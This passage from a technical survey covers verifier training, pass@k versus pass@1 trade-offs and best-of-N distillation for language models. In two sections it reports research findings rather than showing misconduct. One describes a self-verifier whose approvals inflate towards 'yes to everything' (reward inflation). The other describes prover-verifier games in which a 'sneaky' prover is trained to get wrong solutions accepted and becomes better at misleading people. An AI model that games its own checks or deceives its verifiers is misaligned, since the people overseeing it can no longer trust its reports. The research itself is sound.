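A frozen verifier can work well when it doesn't control the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a generator in a loop of checking and revising. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it and explains what is wrong. After a rejection, the generator revises the solution using the feedback. The loop ends at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of rounds. The verifier therefore both selects candidates and shapes the next one through its feedback.

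Training the verifier is difficult because a right-or-wrong label doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan's method relies on the idea that a model can often find a mistake by comparing an attempt with a correct reference solution, even if it can't find the mistake alone. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, while the student gets only the problem and the attempt. The student writes feedback on the generator's attempts, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The training objective also includes a reward for correct verdicts. Once trained, the verifier needs no reference solution.

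Training the student on feedback it generated itself was important. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's feedback brought no improvement, probably because the student's wording diverged from the teacher's during use and it had not been trained to continue from such text. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

The tests used Qwen3-8B on two groups of competition problems. The model had solved the "hard" problems less than 20% of the time and the "hardest" problems in none of 32 attempts. After up to 20 rounds with the trained verifier, its accuracy was 27.4% on the hard group, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. On the hardest group it reached 5.5%. A 32B model without verification scored 17.8% on the hard group and 2.7% on the hardest, though a single attempt by that model uses much less compute than 20 rounds with the smaller one. On the hardest set of science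 questions, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% with the trained verifier, but only to 2.1% with an untrained one.

Wu and Raghunathan separated the value of the feedback from the value of the verdicts by replacing every verdict with the correct one. Feedback from an untrained verifier then added 5.2 points on the hard problems, compared with just a message that the solution seemed wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

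All of those results used a generator that had not been trained in the loop. The next experiment started with a generator that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve and continued training it inside the loop, with the verifier frozen. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one, so a mistake by the verifier could lead to an unhelpful revision but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

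This raised final accuracy by about 33% in relative terms and first-attempt accuracy by about 30%. The second gain is more surprising because the generator writes its first attempt before it has any feedback. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR gave no improvement. The table averages accuracy over the two groups of problems.

| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
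| Ordinary RLVR | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| RLVR starting from half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, checking its own work | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The relative rise from 30.4% to 43.3% is more than 33%, apparently because the first row also lacks the trained verifier at test time. The third row shows that about four fifths of the first-attempt gain did not require the trained verifier. Practising revision seems to have mattered most, and better feedback helped mainly in the later rounds.

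Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with best-of-N, which samples solutions independently, allowing the same number of solutions in each. Revision did better for the original generator and for the one trained in the loop. Best-of-N did better for the generator trained only with ordinary RLVR, because that generator had never learned to use feedback. Revision did not generally narrow the range of the generator's answers at first. Pass@k tended to improve over the first ten rounds, but at larger k it eventually peaked and fell.

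### Alternating updates

Retraining the verifier between phases of generator training keeps the verifier's training data more recent. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this approach for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to check. The verifier is first trained to find problems in proofs. A further check, meta-verification, tests whether those problems are real, which greatly reduces the number of invented faults. The generator is then trained to write proofs that the verifier rates highly, and to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it.

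As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to judge. The developers therefore spend more computation on verifying each difficult proof and use the resulting labels to train the next verifier without human graders. This helps the verifier keep up with the generator, but extra checking cannot remove an error repeated in every check. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar meta-verifier in their own loop and saw little effect, but they used GPT-5.2 because they had no access to the original.

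Alternation also works when one model both generates and verifies, and known answers supply the labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models for mathematics. In the verification phases, each model judged its own recent answers, half of them right and half wrong, so that it could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. The table shows average generation accuracy on six benchmarks.

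| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verification only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verification, then generation | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Training only on verification produced about as good a generator as training on generation, and the 7B model's solutions were about a quarter as long. This may be because the model learned to notice mistakes as it worked. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave the models partial solutions with deliberate errors, the one trained on verification recovered most often.

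The comparison is less striking for the smallest model, because generation training helped it little. Generation training raised its majority-vote accuracy on MATH from 52.2% to 54.2%, and verification training raised it to 55.2%. Verification training also takes more compute per step, since the model must first write the answers it will judge.

Learning to generate did not reliably teach the models to verify. Generation training changed the 1.5B model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions by only 0.4 points and lowered the 3B model's by 4.6, while verification training raised them by 16.7 and 5.9. But the two kinds of training helped the 7B model almost equally, with gains of 4.4 and 5.0 points. The asymmetry may therefore shrink in models larger than 7B, which the experiments did not include.

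### The consensus trap

Without known answers, a model that both generates and verifies has to create its own labels, usually by majority vote. Rewarding the samples that agree with the vote can work surprisingly well even when the winning answer is wrong, because many of the rewards can still be correct. Suppose that four of ten samples share one wrong answer, five give various other wrong answers and one is right. The five other wrong answers correctly get zero reward, so half of the rewards are correct. If training then makes nine samples give the popular wrong answer and the tenth is right, every reward is incorrect.

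Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. In one run with a 1.7B model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the samples became more alike, while the majority answer stayed right on about 70% of problems. Discarding problems with low agreement didn't solve this, because many of the model's wrong answers also had high agreement.

Their method, CoVerRL, adds a check before the majority answer becomes a label:

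1. The model writes 32 solutions and takes the most common answer as a provisional label.
2. In its verifier role, it checks up to eight solutions that reached this answer. If it does not approve more than half of them, training skips the problem.
3. Otherwise, the verifier trains on solutions with the majority answer, labelled correct, and an equal number of judgments of the rarest answer, labelled incorrect.
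4. The model revises solutions that its verifier role rejected, and learns from the results.

The third step can work even though the majority vote supplies the labels that train the verifier to overrule that vote. The majority answer is right much more often than the rarest one, so a verifier trained on many problems can learn what sound reasoning looks like and then reject a popular answer with poor reasoning behind it.

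In the same setting, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of rewards stayed correct. Across three models, CoVerRL improved average first-attempt accuracy by 2.7 to 3.8 points over majority-vote training, and final accuracy by 4.7 to 5.9 points. The verifier's rate of catching wrong majority answers rose from about 22% to only about 50%, although it rejected just 5% of the right ones.

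Balanced data mattered here too. Pan and colleagues tried a different revision method with majority-vote labels and no balancing. The verifier came to reject nearly everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. That method also used a different training algorithm, so balance may not explain the whole difference.

### Reward inflation

A verifier that shares parameters with its generator can also fail by approving too much. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this with instructions that have several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. The verifier checks each requirement, and the reward is the share it approves. If the verifier's reward r depends on the same parameters as the generator, the product rule splits the gradient of the average reward into two parts:

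average of r × ∇ log π(y|x) + average of ∇r

The first part makes good answers more likely. The second raises the verifier's scores for the model's current answers, and it is zero when the verifier is a separate model. When one model does both jobs, even an update that follows only the first part can change the verifier, because the generator and verifier share parameters. They also share biases, so the verifier tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answers that the generator often produces.

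Without safeguards, the verifier drifted towards saying yes to everything. The measured reward rose, but the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following with exact rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Dash and colleagues added several safeguards:

- training the verifier on examples with known labels
- adding recent answers on which repeated checks mostly agreed
- penalising yes votes on answers that failed at least one requirement
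- averaging several verdicts per requirement

With all of these safeguards, the score rose to 77.0%, but those runs lasted only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would still hold at step 400. A separate verifier with 120 billion parameters did much better, reaching 84.0% after 200 steps. Using the starting model as a separate verifier left the score at 73.8%, so avoiding inflation was not enough without a good verifier.

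### Opposed roles

Developers can train a model to find the verifier's weaknesses rather than wait for the generator to find them by chance. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) did this with GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.

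Each round first trains the verifier on a balanced mix of solutions from earlier provers, with labels from the known answers. The prover then trains against the new verifier in both roles. A verifier that accepted every solution would do badly, because about half of its examples come from a prover trained to fool it. The verifier still lags the prover by a round, because it has not yet trained on the tricks the prover will learn next.

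The aim is completeness and soundness, two properties from the theory of proof systems. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same class can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Real language models do not meet that condition, and training may not find the equilibrium.

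Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the only verifier in training was a small model. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people when given a different instruction.

A model rewarded only for correctness reached the highest accuracy, but people found its solutions difficult to check. The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the correctness-only model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy relative to the correctness-only model a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to reduce it by dividing the work between a solver, which is trained only to be correct,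 and a separate translator, which turns the solver's solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper proves that the equilibria of this game correspond exactly to translators that are faithful and checkable.

### Amplification without compounding

Repeated training might keep raising a system's ability if better verifiers produce better generators, whose answers then train better verifiers. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested the generator's half of this cycle without a stronger model. The task was to infer a short text-editing program from two examples of its input and output. An exact interpreter discarded any candidate that failed those examples, and a learned verifier chose among the rest. The chosen program counted as correct if it also passed hidden examples. The generator and the learned verifier were versions of the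 same 4B Qwen3 model.

The learned verifier raised the success rate by 9.1 points over taking a candidate program that passed the two examples. All the gain that Strozzi traced came from tasks where the programs that passed disagreed on the hidden examples. On those tasks, selection was correct 92.5% of the time with the verifier and 53.3% without it.

To train the generator further, Strozzi fine-tuned it on those of its own programs that passed all the checks, then repeated the process. Strozzi did not use the learned verifier in this training. On the easier tasks, the first round raised pass@8 by 7.2 points and the second by 1.9, averaged over four separate runs. On the harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

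Strozzi would have counted the result as compounding if the gains had accelerated or if the trained generator's pass@8 had risen above the starting generator's pass@64, but neither happened.

| Generator | Easier tasks, pass@8 | Easier tasks, pass@64 | Harder tasks, pass@8 | Harder tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

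Self-training increased the frequency of programs that the generator could already find, but it lowered coverage at 64 samples in all four runs. It also left less for the learned verifier to do, because the surviving candidates disagreed less often as training went on.

Two rounds with one small model and one programming language do not rule out compounding gains in other settings. The interpreter could confirm only programs that the generator had already found, and the training did not reward exploration. Wu and Raghunathan's loop adds feedback, and it improved a generator that ordinary training no longer helped. But they ran only one round, so it is unknown whether retraining the verifier on the better generator's mistakes would produce a second gain as large as the first.

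## Accuracy when the model must answer once

A generator trained to supply many candidates will sometimes have to answer without a selector. A user may need a reply at once, extra samples cost money, and many prompts have no test suite or reliable verifier. The system then uses the generator's first sample, and its accuracy is pass@1.

### What training for many samples costs

Walder and Karkhanis measured this loss of single-answer accuracy by training the same models with PKPO at several values of k. They drew 16 samples per prompt, repeated each run three times, and tested on new problems. For programming, they trained on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and tested on HumanEval. The training reward was the share of unit tests passed. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

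| Training | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (ordinary) | **37.7%** | 42.0% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 61.0% |
| k = 2 | 36.8% | **46.6%** | 52.7% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
| k = 4 | 36.5% | 45.0% | **57.1%** | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| k = 8 | 35.8% | 44.4% | 55.1% | **65.6%** | **71.9%** |
| k = 16 (Tang and colleagues' method) | 34.4% | 42.8% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 35.9% | 43.8% | 53.3% | 60.1% | 65.3% |

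For k up to 8, the model trained with a given k had the highest pass@k. Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered pass@1 by 2.0 points and raised pass@16 by 10.9 points. An entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by almost as much but raised pass@16 by only 4.3 points. Setting k equal to the number of samples drawn in training, which makes the gradient estimate noisier, gave worse results than k = 8 in every column.

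In all six comparisons, covering three models on both mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5.1 to 10.9 points. Each pass@1 loss was at least twice its standard error. Some individual entries are less reliable. For a fixed model, eight further samples cannot add more than twice what the previous four added, yet for Llama 3.1 8B trained on programming with k = 4, the fifth to eighth samples added 0.3 points and the next eight added 2.7.

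Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often a selector is available. Suppose a system can check 16 samples perfectly on some requests and must answer the others with one sample. For Gemma 2 9B on programming, k = 8 gives more right answers overall if at least 15% of requests have the selector. For Llama, which lost 3.8 points with one sample and gained 6.5 with the selector, the threshold is 37%.

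### When ordinary training gets stuck

The opposite happened on an easier subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples. Walder and Karkhanis trained on 80% of the puzzles until the model had stopped finding new solutions for 1,000 steps, then tested on the rest. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Training | Training puzzles solved at least once | pass@1 | pass@16 |
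|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (ordinary) | 12.0% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| k = 4 | 82.3% | 22.0% | 38.2% |
| k = 8 | 84.1% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| k = 16 (Tang and colleagues' method) | 22.0% | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| Entropy bonus | 24.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |

During ordinary training, the model never found a correct answer to 88% of the training puzzles, so it had no successes to reinforce on them. With k = 8, it eventually solved most of them at least once, and its single answers also became more accurate. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, whose pass@1 was 3.3% after ordinary training and 29.7% with k = 8.

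Pass@k training also improved the pass@1 of a 7B model on the Enigmata puzzles, and some of that improvement carried over to other tasks. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested the model on KORBench, a reasoning benchmark outside its training data. Its pass@1 was 36.5% before training, 37.7% after ordinary training and 47.7% after pass@k training. On AIME 2025 the figures were 4.2%, 5.4% and 7.1%.

### Why prompts compete

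On any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a weight that is never negative, so the two cannot conflict. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat and colleagues explain how the two gradients can still conflict when each is averaged over prompts.

Let g(x) be ∇p for prompt x, and let w(x) = k(1 − p)^(k−1) be its pass@k weight. Then

G₁ = average of g(x)

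G_k = average of w(x) × g(x)

are the gradients of average pass@1 and average pass@k. A small step of size η along G_k changes pass@1 by about η × (G_k · G₁). The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. Each prompt also has an agreement score,

a(x) = g(x) · G₁

which is positive if improving that prompt tends to improve average pass@1 and negative if it tends to lower it. Substituting the definition of G_k gives

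G_k · G₁ = average of w(x) × a(x)

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of a(x) is G₁ · G₁, or |G₁|². Therefore

G_k · G₁ = (average of w) × |G₁|² + cov(w, a)

The first term is never negative. The covariance is negative when the hard prompts, which have the largest weights, tend to have low agreement scores. If it is negative enough to outweigh the first term, a small step that improves pass@k lowers pass@1. This can happen only if the prompts differ in difficulty, since equal weights would make the covariance zero, and if improving some prompts hurts the average.

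### A two-prompt example

Suppose two prompts look almost identical to the model, but the right answer is A for the easy prompt and B for the hard one. The model usually answers A to both, so its probability p of answering correctly is 0.86 on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one. To a good approximation, one shared parameter controls how often it answers B. If this parameter is raised slightly, p changes at a rate of magnitude p(1 − p), falling at a rate of 0.12 on the easy prompt and rising at a rate of 0.09 on the hard one.

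For pass@1, the average rate is (−0.12 + 0.09)/2 = −0.015, so ordinary training lowers the parameter, which raises accuracy on the easy prompt and reduces it on the hard one. For pass@10, the weights are about 0.0000002 on the easy prompt and 3.9 on the hard one, so the average rate is about +0.17 and training raises the parameter.

The covariance formula gives the same result. The agreement scores are −0.12 × −0.015 = 0.0018 for the easy prompt and 0.09 × −0.015 = −0.0014 for the hard one. The average weight is 1.9, so the first term is 1.9 × 0.015², or 0.0004. Adding the covariance, −0.0030, gives a total of −0.0026. The total is negative, so the gradients conflict.

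In the paper's version of this example, a second parameter lets the model distinguish the prompts slightly. One large step along the pass@10 gradient then has this effect:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p before | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| p after | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| pass@10 before | nearly 1 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| pass@10 after | nearly 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With ten samples, the loss on the easy prompt is invisible. With one, it outweighs the gain on the hard prompt.

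The formula describes only the next step of training. With enough further steps, the second parameter could let the model distinguish the two prompts and answer both correctly, so a conflict at this step doesn't mean pass@1 must end up lower.

A larger k makes a conflict more likely if the interfering prompts are also the hardest. Suppose a share q of prompts have agreement scores of −m or lower and success probabilities of at most ε. All the others have success probabilities of at least δ, and no agreement score exceeds B. The gradients must then conflict whenever

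k > 1 + log[(1 − q)B / (qm)] / log[(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)]

With q = 0.2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and B = 10m, the threshold is 7.3, so k = 8 guarantees a conflict. If the model gets better at the other prompts and δ rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 3.5. Real prompts may not divide so neatly, and a conflict can also occur below the threshold.

### Interference in real models

Barakat and colleagues looked for this effect in two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. From 2,000 MATH problems, they kept only those that the model almost always or almost never solved, which left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones for the 8B model. The average agreement score was positive, but it became negative when the problems were given their pass@k weights. The test was deliberately severe because it excluded all problems of medium difficulty, and it used only the final layer's gradients.

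Most pairs of prompts did not interfere. Improving one problem tended to hurt the other in 5.6% of HumanEval pairs for a 1.5B model, and in 23.3% of pairs among 60 MBPP problems for an 8B model. Some of this measured interference must be noise, because the strongest case on HumanEval involved two problems that the model solved in every sample, where ∇p should be close to zero.

More direct evidence comes from five training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already specialised in mathematics. Each run used 2,000 training problems and optimised pass@8 for 500 steps, updating a small set of added parameters. The researchers then drew 32 answers to each of 500 other problems. The last column shows the cosine similarity between the two gradients, their inner product rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

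| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. As the theory predicts, the gradients began to conflict when pass@1 started to fall.

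This result is worse than the one for Gemma. Walder and Karkhanis compared their k = 8 models with ordinarily trained models and found a lower pass@1. Here, pass@1 fell below its level before training, and by more than pass@8 rose. The experiment had no ordinary training run, so it does not show how much pass@1 the model could have gained instead.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares pass@k training with ordinary training, sorted by pass@1 after ordinary training. Changes are in percentage points. Pass@k means pass@16 in the Gemma and Llama rows. The vision model is a ByteDance system, and its figures are averages over two tests with images.

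| Model and task | pass@1 after ordinary training | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | +24.7 | +36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | +26.3 | +35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Enigmata | 12.9% | +5.0 | +8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 15.9% | −1.7 | +5.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | 19.8% | −1.9 | +10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | −1.6 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7% | −2.0 | +10.9 |
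| Qwen2.5 32B, Enigmata | 45.2% | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | −2.5 | +5.1 |
| Vision model, two tests | 63.7% | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4% | −3.8 | +6.5 |

Pass@k training improved single answers in the three cases where ordinary training had achieved least, and slightly worsened them in the other eight. The gap between 12.9% and 15.9% is too small to set a threshold, especially across different tasks. Whether pass@k training helps seems to depend on whether ordinary training has stalled. Gemma 2 2B had a low score on MATH but was still learning, while the larger Gemma had stopped finding solutions to most ARC puzzles. A developer can check for a stall by tracking the share of training problems that the model has ever solved.

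How much pass@8 training lowers pass@1 also depends on the stage of training, for a related reason. If p is between 0 and 0.05 on every prompt, the pass@8 weights range only from 8 down to 5.6, so the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients are nearly parallel and pass@1 suffers little. Once the model reliably solves some prompts, their weights fall almost to zero, and training no longer counteracts updates that help the hard prompts but hurt these. The 1.5B model in the five runs was already at that stage when training began, with a pass@1 of 70%.

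Larger values of k reduce pass@1 more. Each increase in k lowered Gemma's pass@1 on programming, and in supervised fine-tuning, Compute Aligned Training with N = 64 lowered pass@1 by 2.3 points. Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried emphasizing the hardest problems even more than pass@k training does. Pass@k rose faster early in training, but pass@1 improved more slowly.

Training on two sets of prompts with the same average pass@1 can still give different results, because the results also depend on how the prompts' gradients interact. Depending on the set, learning the hard prompts may teach a method that also helps with the easy ones, or it may displace one that works most of the time. Barakat and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the agreement scores of hard prompts before choosing a large k. None of the other experiments in the table measured these scores, so differences in interference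 remain a possible but unmeasured explanation for their results.

### Lowering k during training

If pass@k training helps most when the model is stuck and hurts most later, one remedy is to start with a large k and then reduce it. When Walder and Karkhanis switched from k = 8 to k = 1 after 1,500 steps, pass@1 began to rise faster. The final model's pass@1 matched that of ordinary training, and its pass@k was higher at every larger k they measured.

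The switch restores the training signal on prompts that the model now solves often. At p = 0.6, for example, the pass@8 weight is 0.013, compared with 1 in ordinary training.

Chen, Qin and colleagues found a similar recovery with two-stage training. The vision model's average pass@1 was 63.7% after ordinary training, 63.0% after pass@k training and 64.4% after both stages. Its pass@k was also highest after both stages, at 80.7%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. The extra training in the second stage may account for part of the gain.

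Neither project established when to switch from pass@k training to ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis tried one schedule. A long second stage of ordinary training could eventually cause the diversity collapse that pass@k training had avoided.

### Mixing the two objectives

Another option is to use both objectives throughout training. Chen, Qin and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In Combination Training, an answer's advantage is

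p̂ × (pass@k advantage) + (1 − p̂) × (pass@1 advantage)

where p̂ is the share of sampled answers to the prompt that are right. It may seem odd to use the pass@1 advantage on hard prompts, but in their method the pass@k advantages are small, so the pass@1 advantage speeds up learning there. On easy prompts, the pass@k advantage is close to zero and prevents overtraining. On Enigmata, this mixture gave a higher pass@1 and pass@8 than pass@k training alone.

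Their other method, Adaptive Training, ranks the prompts by the model's entropy. The half with higher entropy, where the model's answers already vary, gets pass@1 advantages, and the other half gets pass@k advantages. In their experiments, this scored higher on both measures than using either kind of advantage alone. Unlike a fixed schedule, it can switch each prompt at a different time, depending on the model's entropy on that prompt.

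Neither mixture checks whether prompts interfere. Barakat and colleagues propose three remedies that address the conflict more directly, but have not tested them:

- capping the weights of hard prompts
- giving less weight to prompts with negative agreement scores
- changing any update that would lower pass@1

A simple version of the third would remove the part of G_k that points against G₁. To first order, pass@1 would then stay constant, and the update would keep a fraction 1 − c² of its effect on pass@k, where c is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. At the end of the five runs, c was −0.25, so this change would have reduced the immediate gain in pass@8 by only about 6%. The main difficulty is estimating both gradients accurately enough at every step.

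When no selector is available, a developer can also try lowering the sampling temperature, which requires no training. In the two-prompt example, pass@10 training reduced p on the easy prompt from 0.86 to 0.72, but A was still the more likely answer. A model that always gave its most likely answer would be right on the easy prompt and wrong on the hard one both before and after training, so its accuracy would not fall. It is unknown how much of the accuracy lost in the real experiments a lower temperature would recover.

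### Distilling the selected answers

The last remedy is distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of another system, in this case best-of-N. The selector is needed only during training, and the finished model answers with a single sample.

If every answer is either right or wrong and the selector is perfect, a model that exactly reproduced the output distribution of best-of-N would have a pass@1 equal to the original model's pass@N.

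However, distillation can teach a model to give the answers a selector would choose only if the model can predict those choices from the prompt. It cannot supply information that only the checker has. In the earlier example with three answers, an exact checker with enough candidates would always find the right one. A model fine-tuned on the checker's choices would learn only to give each answer as often as it is right, so it would be right on 46% of prompts. It could reach 60% by always giving the most likely answer.

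The experiments on distillation mostly use graded preferences instead. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) calculates how often a model that exactly copied best-of-n would beat the original model. If a learned reward model ranks the answers, the probability is n/(n + 1), because a single sample from the original model is as likely to be the best as any of the other n. The win rate is therefore 67% for n = 2, 89% for n = 8 and 97% for n = 32. The paper also proves that hardly any other way of changing the model achieves a higher win rate while staying equally close to the original. It shows that standard preference training produces essentially the same result as best-of-n if the reward is first transformed in a particular way.

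### Three ways to copy best-of-N

The simplest way to copy best-of-N is supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers. This penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-N would give, but much less for producing poor ones. The alternative is to penalise the model for giving answers that best-of-N would rarely choose. Apart from a small correction for repeated answers, this means maximising

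(N − 1) × average of log Q − KL(π ‖ π₀)

where Q is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the new model π has moved from the original π₀. A larger N lets the model move further in pursuit of a higher rank.

Because of the logarithm, this training mainly rewards a model for avoiding bad answers, while training for a selector mainly rewards it for producing good ones, even if some of its other candidates are bad. Raising an answer from the 5th percentile to the median adds 2.3 to log Q, while raising it from the median to the 95th percentile adds only 0.64. Under the reward that Balashankar and colleagues derived for best-of-4, the same changes add about 0.01 and 0.69.

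*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of penalty. The researchers trained a small model to imitate best-of-8 when summarising news articles, using each penalty alone and an equal mixture of the two. The model trained with the mixture came close to best-of-8 by both measures, and its answers ranked about as highly as those of the model trained only to avoid unlikely answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers produced lower-ranked answers.

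Repeatedly training a model to imitate best-of-2 avoids the need to draw large numbers of samples. Best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so five rounds would in principle give best-of-32. In practice, each round's imitation is imperfect, and after too many rounds the model can exploit errors in the reward model. On Google's Gemma models, the repeated method achieved a better balance between reward and distance from the original model than standard reinforcement learning did.

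BoNBoN, a method from Gui and colleagues, uses the worst of the n answers as well as the best. It fine-tunes the model on the best answer and also widens the gap in log-probability between the best and the worst. According to the theory, this gap should grow by an average of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is about 18 for n = 8. On a dialogue task, the resulting model had a high win rate with little change in response length, while other methods had to change the model more to win as often.

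Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used only the penalty for unlikely answers and compared their method with several others. On the first task, writing positive movie reviews, real best-of-N did best, but it needs N samples per answer. Among the trained models, theirs accounted for half of the best trade-offs between win rate and distance from the original model, while BoNBoN accounted for 4%. Gui and colleagues, in contrast, found their own method best, so the ranking of the methods probably depends on the task and settings.

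The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, with N = 100 and a larger, separate reward model scoring the summaries. Real best-of-N again scored highest at every temperature, and Amini and colleagues' distilled model came closest. It clearly beat standard reinforcement learning at low temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. In one example from the paper, the original model's summary scored 3.1, the distilled model's 6.8 and the best-of-100 summary 9.2, so distillation recovered about 60% of the improvement while generating one summary instead of 100.

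All three projects measured learned preference scores, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on mathematics or code. In Chow and colleagues' experiments on MATH, training for best-of-32 raised single-sample accuracy by four points without any distillation. The closest test of distillation with an exact check is Strozzi's self-training, which fine-tuned a generator on those of its own programs that had passed the check. That generator lost coverage at 64 samples. A model that exactly reproduced best-of-N would lose nothing when a selector was available again, because choosing the best of k samples from it would be equivalent to choosing the best of kN from the original.

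## What answer frequencies and stated confidence still mean

A user who receives a single answer also needs to know how far to trust it. There are three common ways to get a confidence from a language model:

- **Text probability** is the probability the model gives to the exact words it wrote. "Paris" and "It's Paris" have separate probabilities, even though they are the same answer.
- **Answer frequency**, or agreement, is the share of samples that give an answer in any wording. If 45 of 50 samples name Paris, its frequency is 90%.
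- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes after its answer, such as "90% sure".

Answer frequencies or stated confidence are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that answers with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers, as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A selector that compares candidates needs a good ranking, but a system that abstains whenever it is less than 80% likely to be right also needs calibrated confidence.

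### Agreement after training for eight samples

Base models, which have only learned to predict the next token, often have well-calibrated answer frequencies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this through the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Making the answer slightly less likely would lower the loss, so training tends to close the gap. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer.

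Their roughly 650 experiments support the explanation. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, including small ones, were well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step on school mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many samples gave other answers.

Training for a selector removes the reason for frequencies to match beliefs. In the earlier example with three answers, the ideal generator for k samples gives them this often:

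| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is right | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Frequency for k = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Frequency for k = 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Frequency for k = 3 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Frequency for k = 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

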